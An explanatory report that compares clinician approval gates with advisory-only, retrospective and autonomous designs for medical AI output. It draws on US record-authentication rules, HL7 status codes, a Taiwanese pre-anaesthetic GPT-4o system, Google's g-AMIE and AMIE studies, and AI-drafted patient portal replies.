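# Clinician approval gates on medical AI output compared with advisory-only designs

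## What it means to hold AI output until a clinician authenticates it

Artificial intelligence (AI) now drafts much of what doctors and nurses used to write themselves, including visit summaries, replies to patients, scan readings and dose changes. Much of this software counts as clinical decision support, an older term for software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Hospitals can place a human decision between the software's output and its effect on a patient in different ways. Some systems hold every output until a named clinician approves it, while others show it as advice that the clinician may use or ignore. The difference matters legally because some statutes require approval and others exempt software that only advises, and it matters to patients because the two designs let different mistakes through.

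The usual terms don't clearly separate systems that hold output for a clinician's approval from those that only advise. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review with a core of 134 studies, found no standard terms. The most common distinction they report is between "human-in-the-loop" systems, which need a person's participation to function, and "human-on-the-loop" systems, which a person may watch and interrupt. But they also use "human-in-the-loop" for any human input that has an operational effect on how people build, deploy or govern an AI system, including labeling training images. A patient who hears that there is a human in the loop therefore still doesn't know whether a doctor had to sign anything. This report needs four narrower terms.

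### One recommendation under four arrangements

A hypothetical patient, a 74-year-old woman, takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day for diabetes. A new blood test suggests her kidney function has declined since the spring. Software that reads laboratory results as they arrive generates a recommendation to halve the dose.

Under an *approval gate*, AI output has no effect on care or the record until a clinician authenticates it. Authentication here means that an identified, authorised person approves a specific entry and the approval is recorded, usually by electronic signature. For example, if the software drafts an order reducing a patient's dose from 2,000 mg to 1,000 mg, the order waits in the physician's queue, where the pharmacy cannot see it. If the physician is on leave and nobody covers her queue, the patient keeps taking 2,000 mg.

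An *advisory-only design* shows the physician the same recommendation but doesn't require her to approve it before acting. The recommendation appears as a line of text beside the blood result. If she agrees with it, she writes and signs her own order as usual. Her signature applies only to that order, and the AI's text stays beside the result. If she disagrees or never opens the panel, she can still renew the old dose.

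In *retrospective review*, people check all or a sample of the AI's decisions after they have taken effect. For example, the software cuts a patient's dose on Monday, and the pharmacy dispenses the new prescription on Tuesday. On Friday, a pharmacist reviews the week's changes and either keeps this one or reverses it.

In *autonomous operation*, the output takes effect with no human decision on the individual case. The woman's dose changes on Monday without anyone deciding whether it should. The hospital may still monitor totals, such as how many doses the software cuts in a month.

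The arrangements differ most clearly in what happens if the clinician does nothing. Behind a gate, the AI's change does not happen, and in an advisory-only design, the clinician's own plan stands. Under retrospective review and in autonomous operation, the AI's change stands at least until Friday. If the recommendation is wrong because the blood sample came from a different patient, it does harm behind a gate only if the physician signs it, and as advice only if she reads and believes it. Under retrospective review the patient takes the wrong dose for some days, and in autonomous operation the patient takes it until somebody notices. If the recommendation is right, autonomous operation helps the patient soonest, on Monday, while a gate delays the benefit until the physician gets to the queue, and advice may never help.

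One product can combine these arrangements. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) covers "agents", AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, such as querying a record, looking up a guideline and calculating a score. It calls the line between recommendation and execution critical, and it calls for explicit clinical approval of high-impact decisions while the agent does preparatory work within set limits. The article is a viewpoint and reports no trial, and what would need approval depends largely on who decides which actions count as high-impact. Arrangements can also change over time, as in Utah, which plans to phase out physician approval of AI prescriptions.

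### What it is to authenticate an entry

Authentication is much older than medical AI. In the United States, the main rule for hospitals is 42 CFR 482.24(c), one of the conditions for taking part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. *Condition of participation*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires every entry in a patient's record to be readable and complete and to carry a date and time. Whoever is responsible for the service, or for evaluating it, must also authenticate the entry, on paper or electronically. Software can hardly be responsible in that sense, so a person needs to answer for any AI text that enters the record.

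The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained to its hospital inspectors what authentication requires in *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). A hospital must be able to identify the author of each entry. It must also have a method that requires each author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. Nobody may lend a signature stamp or an authentication code to a colleague. The hospital must show how it prevents changes to an electronic entry after authentication. The signature needs its own date and time, because the date printed on a document may not be the date on which anyone reviewed it. The March 2026 revision, CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), changed the guidance on neighbouring paragraphs of the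 rule but not this passage.

CMS also ruled out two shortcuts. One is "auto-authentication", in which a physician authenticates an entry that she cannot review because no one has transcribed it yet or the system cannot display it. The other is counting an entry as authenticated if nobody objects within a set time.

The Hinsdale Surgical Center in Illinois used both shortcuts around 1999, and a trade article, *Electronic signatures aid transcription efficiencies*, explains why in sympathetic terms. Physicians there dictated their reports by telephone. The centre used to mail each doctor a copy of the typed report to read, sign and mail back, and an unsigned copy often sat in the chart for more than a week. Under the new system, all but a few of the centre's 140 physicians agreed in advance to an "electronic signature" line at the foot of each report. They then had 72 hours to send corrections,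 after which the centre assumed that everything was correct. Joyce Graves, who ran the records department, had feared that a signed report would go on file with blanks where the typist had not understood the dictation, but she said this never happened.

Graves's own proofreading, described in the article, explains a good part of that success. She read the reports while coding them and withheld the signature line from any with blanks or obvious errors. So someone did check the text, but not the physician whose signature appeared under it. Physicians' signatures were added before they read the reports, if they read them at all. The finished record didn't show whether a physician had read the report and agreed with it or had left the envelope unopened, which is why CMS requires a method for determining that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created. An AI system that files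 its own notes "unless the doctor objects within three days" would repeat the Hinsdale arrangement, but with software that is less accountable than a typist.

The hospital rule does not, however, amount to an approval gate, because it requires a signature but leaves largely open whether staff may act before getting it. A hospital can therefore meet every authentication rule while its staff act on unsigned text. Physicians must authenticate orders "promptly", including spoken ones, which nurses commonly carry out before anyone signs. In a letter on standing orders (treatment instructions that staff may start under a protocol the hospital has already approved), CMS wrote that the timing of the paperwork should not be a barrier to effective emergency response. Similarly, according to *History and Physical* by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, none of its standards specifically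 requires the author of a dictated presurgical examination report to sign it before the procedure goes ahead.

Authentication becomes a gate when a *hard stop*, a software block that a clinician cannot pass by dismissing a warning, keeps the draft from taking effect. Hospitals already use hard stops outside AI. *Admission Order Regulation Change Brings Relief*, an article in the medical coding trade publication ICD10monitor, describes hospitals whose software will not let a patient leave until the physician has authenticated the original admission order. If the physician is a surgeon in the middle of an operation, the patient may wait several hours in a bed that somebody else needs. The article argues that there should be a way around the block in such cases. Any gate on AI output can cause similar delays when the clinician is unavailable.

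### How software holds a draft

A gate that rests on a policy document alone is only a request to staff. To enforce one, the software has to go through a sequence of this kind:

1. The AI's account has permission to create drafts and nothing else. It cannot place an order, file a note or send a message.
2. Each draft goes into the queue of a clinician who has authority over that sort of decision.
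3. The clinician opens the draft, compares it with the patient's data, and then signs it, edits and signs it, or rejects it.
4. The software ties the signature to the exact version on the screen. A common method is to compute a short digital fingerprint of the text and store it with the signer's name and the time; if anyone changes a word later, the fingerprint no longer matches and the signature lapses.
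5. Only now does the software release the entry to the record, the pharmacy or the patient.
6. A log keeps both the AI's original and the signed version.

Physicians already do the middle of this sequence with dictated notes. Kaiser Permanente's *Transcription Authentication Job Aid*, an instruction sheet for physicians at the large US health system, covers notes transcribed by a typist. The note appears in a folder of the physician's inbox, and the physician has five calendar days to review it for content, accuracy and completeness, edit it if necessary and click "Sign". If the note concerns the wrong patient, the physician is instructed to message staff instead of authenticating it. That last provision is worth copying, because a reviewer who can only edit and sign will be tempted to repair a draft that should be discarded.

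The log is the easiest step to skip, but without it a hospital cannot find out how well its gate works. If the system overwrites the AI's draft with the signed text, nobody can tell how often clinicians corrected the AI or what they missed. The log should also record which version of the model wrote the draft, since vendors change models with little notice.

Health-data standards already have terms for these stages. HL7, an international standards organisation, maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format in which record systems exchange prescriptions, reports and notes. In HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, a "draft" prescription is not yet actionable, for example because it requires sign-off, while an "active" one is. The physician's signature in step 3 should move the metformin order from "draft" to "active". IHE's *Medication Prescription and Dispense (MPD)*,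 a draft profile by a group that works out how to apply such standards, separates this status, which shows whether anyone may act on the order, from the pharmacy's progress in filling it.

A second field records what kind of request it is, and HL7 requires both fields in every prescription. *MedicationRequest Intent Codes*, a copy of the HL7 list hosted by the health-software company Health Samurai, defines a "proposal" as a suggestion that gives nobody authority to act and an "order" as a demand that does give that authority. The two designs fit these codes fairly well. In an advisory-only design, the AI's output is a proposal and remains one whatever the clinician does with it. With an approval gate, the AI writes an order that is still a draft.

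Under HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status*, a report that an AI has written and no one has read is "partial", meaning that its data may be incomplete or unverified. Hospital staff often call an unsigned report "preliminary", but HL7 uses that term for a type of partial report in which verified early results are available. A report becomes "final" when it is complete and an authorised person has verified it. If someone finds a mistake after that, the status changes to "corrected". A report that should never have existed becomes "entered in error", and HL7 warns that people may already have based decisions on it. HL7's general scheme maps both "partial" and "preliminary" to "draft", so a receiving system that reads only the general state cannot distinguish a verified early result from an unread one.

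These codes work as a gate only if every system that receives a draft is built not to act on it.

A clinician's approval of an AI-written entry may not be visible to later readers. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), by a contributor to HL7's work on this problem, distinguishes data created entirely by AI, data suggested by AI and approved by a human, and data that a human produced with some help from AI. HL7's resulting guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, does not require these distinctions. It requires a label on every entry that AI has influenced, but the label does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output. An optional provenance record can show this by listing the AI as author and a person as verifier. A hospital that receives a labelled entry without that record cannot tell whether the entry passed an approval gate.

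At least one small system of this type is in daily use. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes software that the engineer Malte Sussdorff runs in two German outpatient practices with about ten doctors. It turns speech into text, replaces identifying details with pseudonyms, and passes the result to a language model, which extracts suggested record entries. The software saves the entries, with a provenance record attached, only after the doctor approves them. When Sussdorff presented the system, he was not yet adding the AI label as well, and he opened a ticket for it during the call.

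### The pre-anaesthetic system in Taiwan

*GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in New Taipei City that prepares assessments of patients before surgery. At midnight the software retrieves the next day's operating list, strips names from the records, and sends the histories, medication lists and test results to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. The model returns a structured report for each patient, which is stored in the hospital database. The report includes the patient's class on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale of physical status, where class I means healthy, and rates the risk of nausea and vomiting after the operation as low, moderate or high. The anaesthesiologist opens the report while visiting the patient, but nothing from it formally enters the medical record until the anaesthesiologist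 has verified it and signed electronically.

Lin and colleagues tested the model's assessments against 600 past cases. When the model was given data from Taiwan's national insurance system, its ASA classes agreed closely with the clinicians' (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Without those data, kappa fell to 0.52. The model put too few patients in the high-risk group for nausea. Of the 22 it put there, 17 became ill, but 32 of the 49 patients who became ill were outside that group.

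These results concern the quality of the drafts. The study did not measure what anaesthesiologists did with them, so it gives no catch rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewing clinician corrects or rejects). It does suggest that some errors would be hard to catch. When a draft misses a high-risk patient, nothing on the page alerts the anaesthesiologist, so she has to recognise the risk unprompted. If the insurance data fail to arrive one night, the drafts will be much worse but look about the same as usual. The study also shows how easily step 6 goes wrong. A vendor managed the model, so the investigators could not establish afterwards exactly which version of GPT-4o had written the reports.

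The gate in this system also controls something narrower than "care". It can keep AI text out of the record and away from other people until the anaesthesiologist signs. But she reads the draft during the visit, before signing, and it may already shape what she asks the patient and what she thinks to examine. No software can prevent that effect, because she has to read the draft to review it.

### What the signature proves

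If a gate works, it guarantees that a named person, with the authority to do so, acted on this output before its release. That is worth having. It gives the patient and the hospital someone to ask, and it means that a fault in the software cannot by itself change a thousand doses overnight. But even this guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The output has no other route to the patient or the staff. A nurse who can read drafts on the ward screen, a patient portal that displays notes as soon as they exist, or a "copy" button beside the draft will each defeat the gate.
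- Only the clinician can use the clinician's signature. No assistant signs with a borrowed code, and the AI has no access to the signing function.
- Silence never counts as approval, however long the queue grows.
- What the software releases is the version that the clinician signed, and later changes go back into the queue.
- If there is an emergency bypass, it leaves a mark in the log, so that the hospital knows which outputs went round the gate.

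Authentication does not guarantee that the clinician read the draft, understood it, or was right to approve it. CMS asks the author to verify accuracy, but the signature gives the hospital only a name and a time to inspect afterwards. If a log shows a signature two seconds after the draft was opened, that is good evidence that nobody read it, but a gap of two minutes does little to show that someone did. The record rules also do not require attention to each item. For preprinted order sets, CMS accepts one signature on the last page plus initials beside any changes, and does not ask for initials at every ticked box. A clinician can similarly approve an AI-drafted care plan with fifteen items in one click.

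The best-known reason to expect unread or half-read approvals is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Lin and colleagues cite work in which physicians' satisfaction with a language model's answers did not necessarily match the answers' accuracy, and they warn that a clinician's acceptance of an output is no evidence that it is correct. Once a gate exists, however, it is easy to trust whatever has passed it. An earlier build of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* suggested that where a human has verified an AI result, a later user may be able to rely on it "with less scrutiny". That is sensible if the verifier was careful. If she was rushing through dozens of drafts, the next doctor will check the result less carefully because of a review that did not take place, and the patient would have been safer if the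 result had been labelled "unreviewed".

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting a correct AI output or changing it in a harmful way. This is called *wrongful rejection*, and it gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because it looks like diligence.

### Counting the errors

How much these failures matter depends on how good the AI is and how good the clinicians are without it. A little arithmetic makes the dependence visible. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A reviewer who turns down an output has to decide the case herself, and she can be wrong too. Let *bw* be her own error rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and *br* her own error rate on the cases that the AI gets right. It is reasonable to make *bw* the larger, since cases that defeat the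 software are often hard for people as well. The share of cases that end in error behind a gate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + *e*·*c*·*bw* + (1 − *e*)·*r*·*br*

The first term counts wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. The second counts wrong outputs that she catches but replaces with her own mistakes, and the third counts correct outputs that she rejects and replaces with mistakes.

In an invented example, the AI errs in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 30% of its errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs. When she decides a case herself, she errs on 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer lets 35 through and stops 15, but gets 4.5 of those 15 wrong herself. She also rejects 47.5 of the 950 correct outputs and gets 4.75 of those rejected cases wrong. The total is about 44 errors, compared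 with 50 without review and 110 if clinicians worked without the AI (15 on the cases the AI gets wrong and 95 on the rest).

Suppose that in the advisory-only design, clinicians look at the advice in 40% of cases, treat it exactly as the reviewer in the gated design would, and decide the other 60% without it. The table gives errors per 1,000 cases for the numbers above, for a much better reviewer, and for a much worse AI.

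| | AI wrong in 5%, catch rate 30% | AI wrong in 5%, catch rate 90% | AI wrong in 30%, catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output with no review | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Approval gate | 44 | 23 | 240 |
| Advisory-only, consulted in 40% of cases | 84 | 75 | 192 |
| Clinicians without AI | 110 | 110 | 160 |

In the first column, the gate does well, but the review contributes little. Clinicians read and sign 1,000 outputs to remove about 6 errors, and nearly all of the improvement over unaided clinicians comes from the AI's accuracy. Only an attentive reviewer, as in the second column, halves the errors in the AI's output. The advisory-only design does worse in both columns because clinicians ignore good advice in 600 of 1,000 cases.

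In the third column the ranking reverses. The clinicians would do best without the software, the gate is worse than the advice, and ignoring the advice protects patients. A gate beats unaided clinicians as long as *e*(1 − *c*)(1 − *bw*) is smaller than (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)*br*. The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts a wrong output but would have been right on her own. The right side is the share in which she accepts a correct output but would have been wrong on her own. With a catch rate of 30%, the two sides are equal when the AI errs in about 16% of cases. With a catch rate of 90%, they are equal at about 58%. A hospital with careful reviewers can therefore tolerate a much higher AI error rate than one whose reviewers approve outputs with little checking.

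When an AI is very accurate, clinician review can add more errors than it removes. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, and the reviewer still catches 30% of its mistakes but makes about 6 correct outputs per 1,000 wrong, the gate leaves about 13 errors per 1,000 cases instead of the 10 there would be without review. A claim that this happens with a real system should rest on measurements of how often reviewers correct wrong outputs and how often they make correct ones wrong.

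The model treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out harm to patients while a draft waits in a queue. It also assumes that clinicians consult advice on a random 40% of cases, when they may well consult it in the hard ones. Its strongest assumption is that the catch rate is the same in both designs, when it could be higher in either. A clinician who must approve a draft knows that her name will go under it, which may make her read more carefully, but she also has a queue to clear. A clinician who chooses to open an advice panel may already have a view to compare with the advice, or she may have opened it because she had none.

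How much the catch rate matters depends on how often the AI errs. When the AI errs in 5% of cases, a gate leaves fewer errors than advice even if the gate's reviewers catch none of the AI's mistakes and readers of the advice catch all of them (about 55 errors compared with about 74). When the AI errs in 30% of cases, the catch rates determine which design leaves fewer errors. If readers of advice catch 30% of the AI's mistakes, a gate does better only if its reviewers catch more than about 53%. Researchers have measured catch rates for AI-drafted replies to patients and found that clinicians let some errors through.

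## Google's g-AMIE, where a physician releases the AI's advice

The pre-anaesthetic software in Taiwan writes for a doctor and doesn't communicate with the patient, so a gate only has to hold one document. Gating is harder when an AI interviews patients itself, because they read each reply immediately. Google has built a gate for this case around AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research chatbot for taking medical histories and working out possible diagnoses. The gated version is called g-AMIE, for "guardrailed" AMIE.

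Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that diagnoses and treatment plans for individual patients are regulated activities that licensed professionals must review and approve. g-AMIE therefore takes the patient's history and leaves the advice to a physician, who reviews the case later, when she has time. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this asynchronous oversight in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*.

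### One consultation, from first question to release

In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, an actor plays Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old with a burning pain in her stomach, and types her complaint into a chat window. The program that answers is one of three "agents" in g-AMIE, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash language model.

This dialogue agent works in three phases. In the first, it asks the patient about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits, and updates a summary before each reply. It moves on once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a turn limit. In the second phase, it asks questions that help distinguish between the diagnoses on the list, and revises the list as she answers. In the third, it repeats its summary to her and asks whether anything is missing.

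Zhang's most worrying symptom came out in the third phase, when she said she had vomited twice in the past week. The vomit looked like coffee grounds, which suggests bleeding in the upper gut. She then asked whether she might have cancer. The chatbot replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review the conversation and email her instructions.

A second agent, the guardrail agent, checks every reply for individualised medical advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to avoid keeping the patient waiting.

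After the chat, the third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and Plan. It then drafts a message to the patient. Zhang's draft listed a peptic ulcer first and stomach cancer lower down, and recommended an urgent endoscopy, a drug to reduce stomach acid and a referral to a specialist.

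The physician reviews all this on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*, which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then either authorise the message or send a standard reply asking for a follow-up consultation. Zhang's physician authorised the message after adding a warning that Zhang should go to hospital, without waiting for the outpatient tests, if the vomiting returned or she noticed blood, severe pain, fever or jaundice.

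### Why this gate needs two barriers

Vedadi and colleagues count two things as individualised medical advice:

- a specific diagnosis, tailored to the patient and based on an interpretation of her symptoms, history or test results;
- a recommendation for management, meaning a treatment plan, medicine, lifestyle change, test, referral or other intervention tailored to her needs.

Under this definition, a chatbot may tell Zhang that it has noted her stomach pain, but not that she probably has an ulcer or should cut out alcohol.

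The cockpit controls only the final message. If the dialogue agent had told Zhang halfway through the chat to double her dose of omeprazole, she could have done so before any physician opened her case. Filtering advice out of the chat wouldn't be enough either, because the advice has to reach her eventually, and it would arrive unchecked without a physician at the release step. A physician could instead follow the chat itself, which is roughly how Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, works. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the chat. But then patients can use the chatbot only when a doctor is available.

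The barrier at release is a hard stop, which makes it stronger than the one in the conversation, which relies on a language model to recognise advice. People don't fully agree on what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80%. The model matched about 96% of the final labels, but those came from the two students who agreed most, so the test left out some of the difficulty.

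The AI's questions can also reveal a possible diagnosis, even though nobody would label them as advice. In the second phase, the AI bases its questions on the diagnoses it is considering, so a patient who is asked three questions in a row about weight loss and family history of cancer may infer that cancer is one of them.

A stricter filter would also delay urgent advice, because "Go to hospital now" is a management recommendation and the definition makes no exception for it. The chatbot told Zhang that her vomit "can be a sign of something significant" and then told her to wait for an email. If a real patient were bleeding, the physician's warning might come too late. A hospital using this design would need a quick reviewer or an explicit exception for emergencies, and preferably both.

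### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in a virtual version of the objective structured clinical examination, a medical school format in which actors present scripted cases. They chose 60 scenarios, favouring conditions that had proved difficult in an earlier study. An actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision.

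Under the same limits as g-AMIE, the 40 clinicians took the history without giving advice, then wrote the note and the draft message themselves. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts in the cockpit without being told which came from the AI, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
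| Conversations rated free of individualised advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Conversations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The filter worked fairly well. The evaluator could not rule out advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations, but was not sure of it in any. A typical borderline case was a remark that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Human lapses were sometimes clearer. One physician, consulted about the dose of an epilepsy drug in pregnancy, told the patient that she needed a blood test and that adjusting the dose was important. However, only one evaluator rated each conversation, and the students often disagreed,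 so the exact percentages are uncertain.

g-AMIE's first-listed diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, and the right one was somewhere on its list in 92%. An automatic scorer produced these figures, and it runs on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE, which would be a concern if the physicians who rated the diagnoses hadn't also put g-AMIE first. The plans were much weaker. They covered 38.5% of the next steps that the scenario writers thought necessary, compared with about 33% and 34% for the two human groups.

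These results don't show how the AI compares with clinicians in ordinary practice, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading them that way. The actors had scripts with known answers. The clinicians had to type, which suits a chatbot better than a doctor, and they had no training in this format. Physicians in particular learn to test diagnoses while they take a history and are used to telling patients what they think, so the ban on advice may have disrupted their reasoning. The comparison is more useful for judging how the approval gate works with drafts of different quality.

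### What the physicians' review changed

The reviewing physicians released 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. In half of the cases, they changed the plan for reasons they considered clinically significant. They often added tests or directed the patient to more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, especially its justifications for the diagnoses.

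Like the human notes, g-AMIE's notes sometimes included details that the conversation did not support or omitted details that mattered. One note left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and so understated the likelihood of an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues found in a qualitative review that the physicians were consistently able to correct invented details. The transcript beside the note probably helps, because the reviewer can check a claim against it in seconds.

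The review did not improve the diagnoses overall. Independent physicians rated the drafts from before and after editing, and found that the edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left the rating unchanged in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. Editing improved the plans' follow-up recommendations but generally made the choice of tests worse. The independent physicians also thought that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43% of cases, and they rated the reviewer's decision as appropriate in only half.

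This is weaker evidence of wrongful rejection than it seems, because a lower rating does not necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis. Some edits removed the reasoning behind a diagnosis to save the next reader's time, and a rater might mark that down. g-AMIE's drafts also started with higher ratings than the others, so they had less room to rise and more to fall. Physicians with no training in the task probably added little to diagnoses that were already good. The study gives no catch rate, because it compares ratings and does not count how many wrong drafts the reviewers corrected.

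Reviewers also depend on what the AI asked. Each scenario had a checklist of "red flag" questions about signs of serious illness, and g-AMIE asked 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. The target wasn't 100%, because good clinicians don't ask every such question. But if the chatbot never asked about black stools, the physician can't learn from the transcript whether the patient had them, and her only option in the cockpit is to request a follow-up.

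Some of the seven physicians interviewed found that remedy too blunt and wanted to phone the patient, order tests or send an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues accept that a different screen might have led to different decisions, so the 93% release rate partly reflects the lack of other options.

Physicians spent about 40% less time on the review than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on full text consultations. Text consultations are slow because everyone has to type, so the saving over a phone call or an ordinary visit could be smaller, or there might be none. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer. The interviewed physicians found the editing mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to write for the patient, the next clinician and the billing department at once.

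### What the trial can show without an advisory-only arm

A physician had to approve the drafts from all three groups before release, so the trial compares the groups that wrote them. It does not compare the approval gate with another way of using g-AMIE.

Comparing the ratings before and after editing is the closest thing to a test of the gate, since patients would have received the unedited messages under autonomous operation. By that measure, the gate added little to average quality. But averages over 60 cases are almost no help in judging how well it stops rare, dangerous drafts. If one draft in 500 were dangerous, there would be only about an 11% chance of seeing any in 60 cases, and stopping those drafts may be the main reason to have a physician there.

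An advisory-only arm would have needed a physician to interview the patient with g-AMIE's note open and then write her own plan. She could have asked the question the AI missed, but the interview would have taken as long as a full consultation, and she might never have read the note. The trial does not show whether her patients would have done better than those whose physician reviewed the case afterwards.

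The trial may also overstate how well the gate would work in a clinic. The reviewers did not know which drafts came from a machine, so the trial could not properly measure automation bias. Their workloads were also light. If each case had one reviewer, the 20 physicians reviewed an average of nine cases each, for a total of 180.

### With real patients, a different kind of supervision

Google's first study of AMIE with real patients did not use this gate. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that from April to November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The list would count as individualised advice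 under g-AMIE's rule, but no physician approved it before the patient read it.

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. She had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if she saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm. Right after each chat, she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. In this report's terms, this was retrospective review of every case with a delay of minutes, plus the power to interrupt.

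The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they stepped in with remarks three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The absence of stops is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff had judged to need emergency care, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching.

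AMIE's output was only advisory for the clinician who then saw the patient. Clinicians received the transcript, a summary and the possible diagnoses. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, they reported having no chance to read the material before the visit, partly because research staff had to send it by email. In the other 44 cases, clinicians found it helpful 75% of the time and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. The 16 visits in Boston went ahead with the material unread, whereas a gate would have held them up until someone read it.

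AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases with a completed visit, but its first choice was right in only 56%. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, but only the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, note that the study had no controlled comparison, so it can't show whether patients fared better than with an ordinary visit. The live supervision also doesn't save any physician time, because it occupies one doctor for the length of the chat and the patient then sees another.

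Nobody has yet published a test of g-AMIE's approval gate with real patients. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that Google and the US healthcare provider Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice in virtual care, and Google has since reported launching the study. The announcement does not specify whether a physician will approve the AI's advice, watch the chats or only receive a summary. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe a separate Google project as an AI "co-clinician" under physician authority. That description also leaves the physician's role open, because a physician can have authority over an AI's advice without having to approve it before release.

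## AI-drafted replies to patients and the errors clinicians miss

Google has tested g-AMIE's gate only with actors, but a simpler gate is already in routine use. Patients write to their doctors through portals, which are secure websites or apps connected to the medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Many record systems now draft replies, but a clinician must send each one. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

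### From the patient's message to the send button

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how AI drafted replies to patient messages at Stanford in the summer of 2023, using software from Epic, an electronic health records company. One language model sorted incoming messages into four categories: general questions, results, medications and paperwork. The category determined the instructions for a second model, GPT-4, which also received the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The system skipped messages that had an attachment, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

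The clinician then saw the message and the draft with two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", neither of which sent anything. A hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, uses the same arrangement. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* that it deliberately gives clinicians no way to send a draft straight to the patient. The AI's text is therefore behind an approval gate, but clinicians can also ignore the draft without rejecting it, as in an advisory-only design, and at most hospitals they usually do.

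*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at the University of California San Diego in which the physician's review worked. A patient who had lost weight on a prescription drug mentioned that the pharmacy had the 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe it but also recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about the patient's trip to Thailand, removed the offer, and asked what the patient thought about the high dose and the risk of side effects.

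The reply ended with a line that the San Diego system adds by default, stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. That was true here, but the same line can appear under a draft that the physician hardly read. California law requires no AI disclosure at all on a message that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

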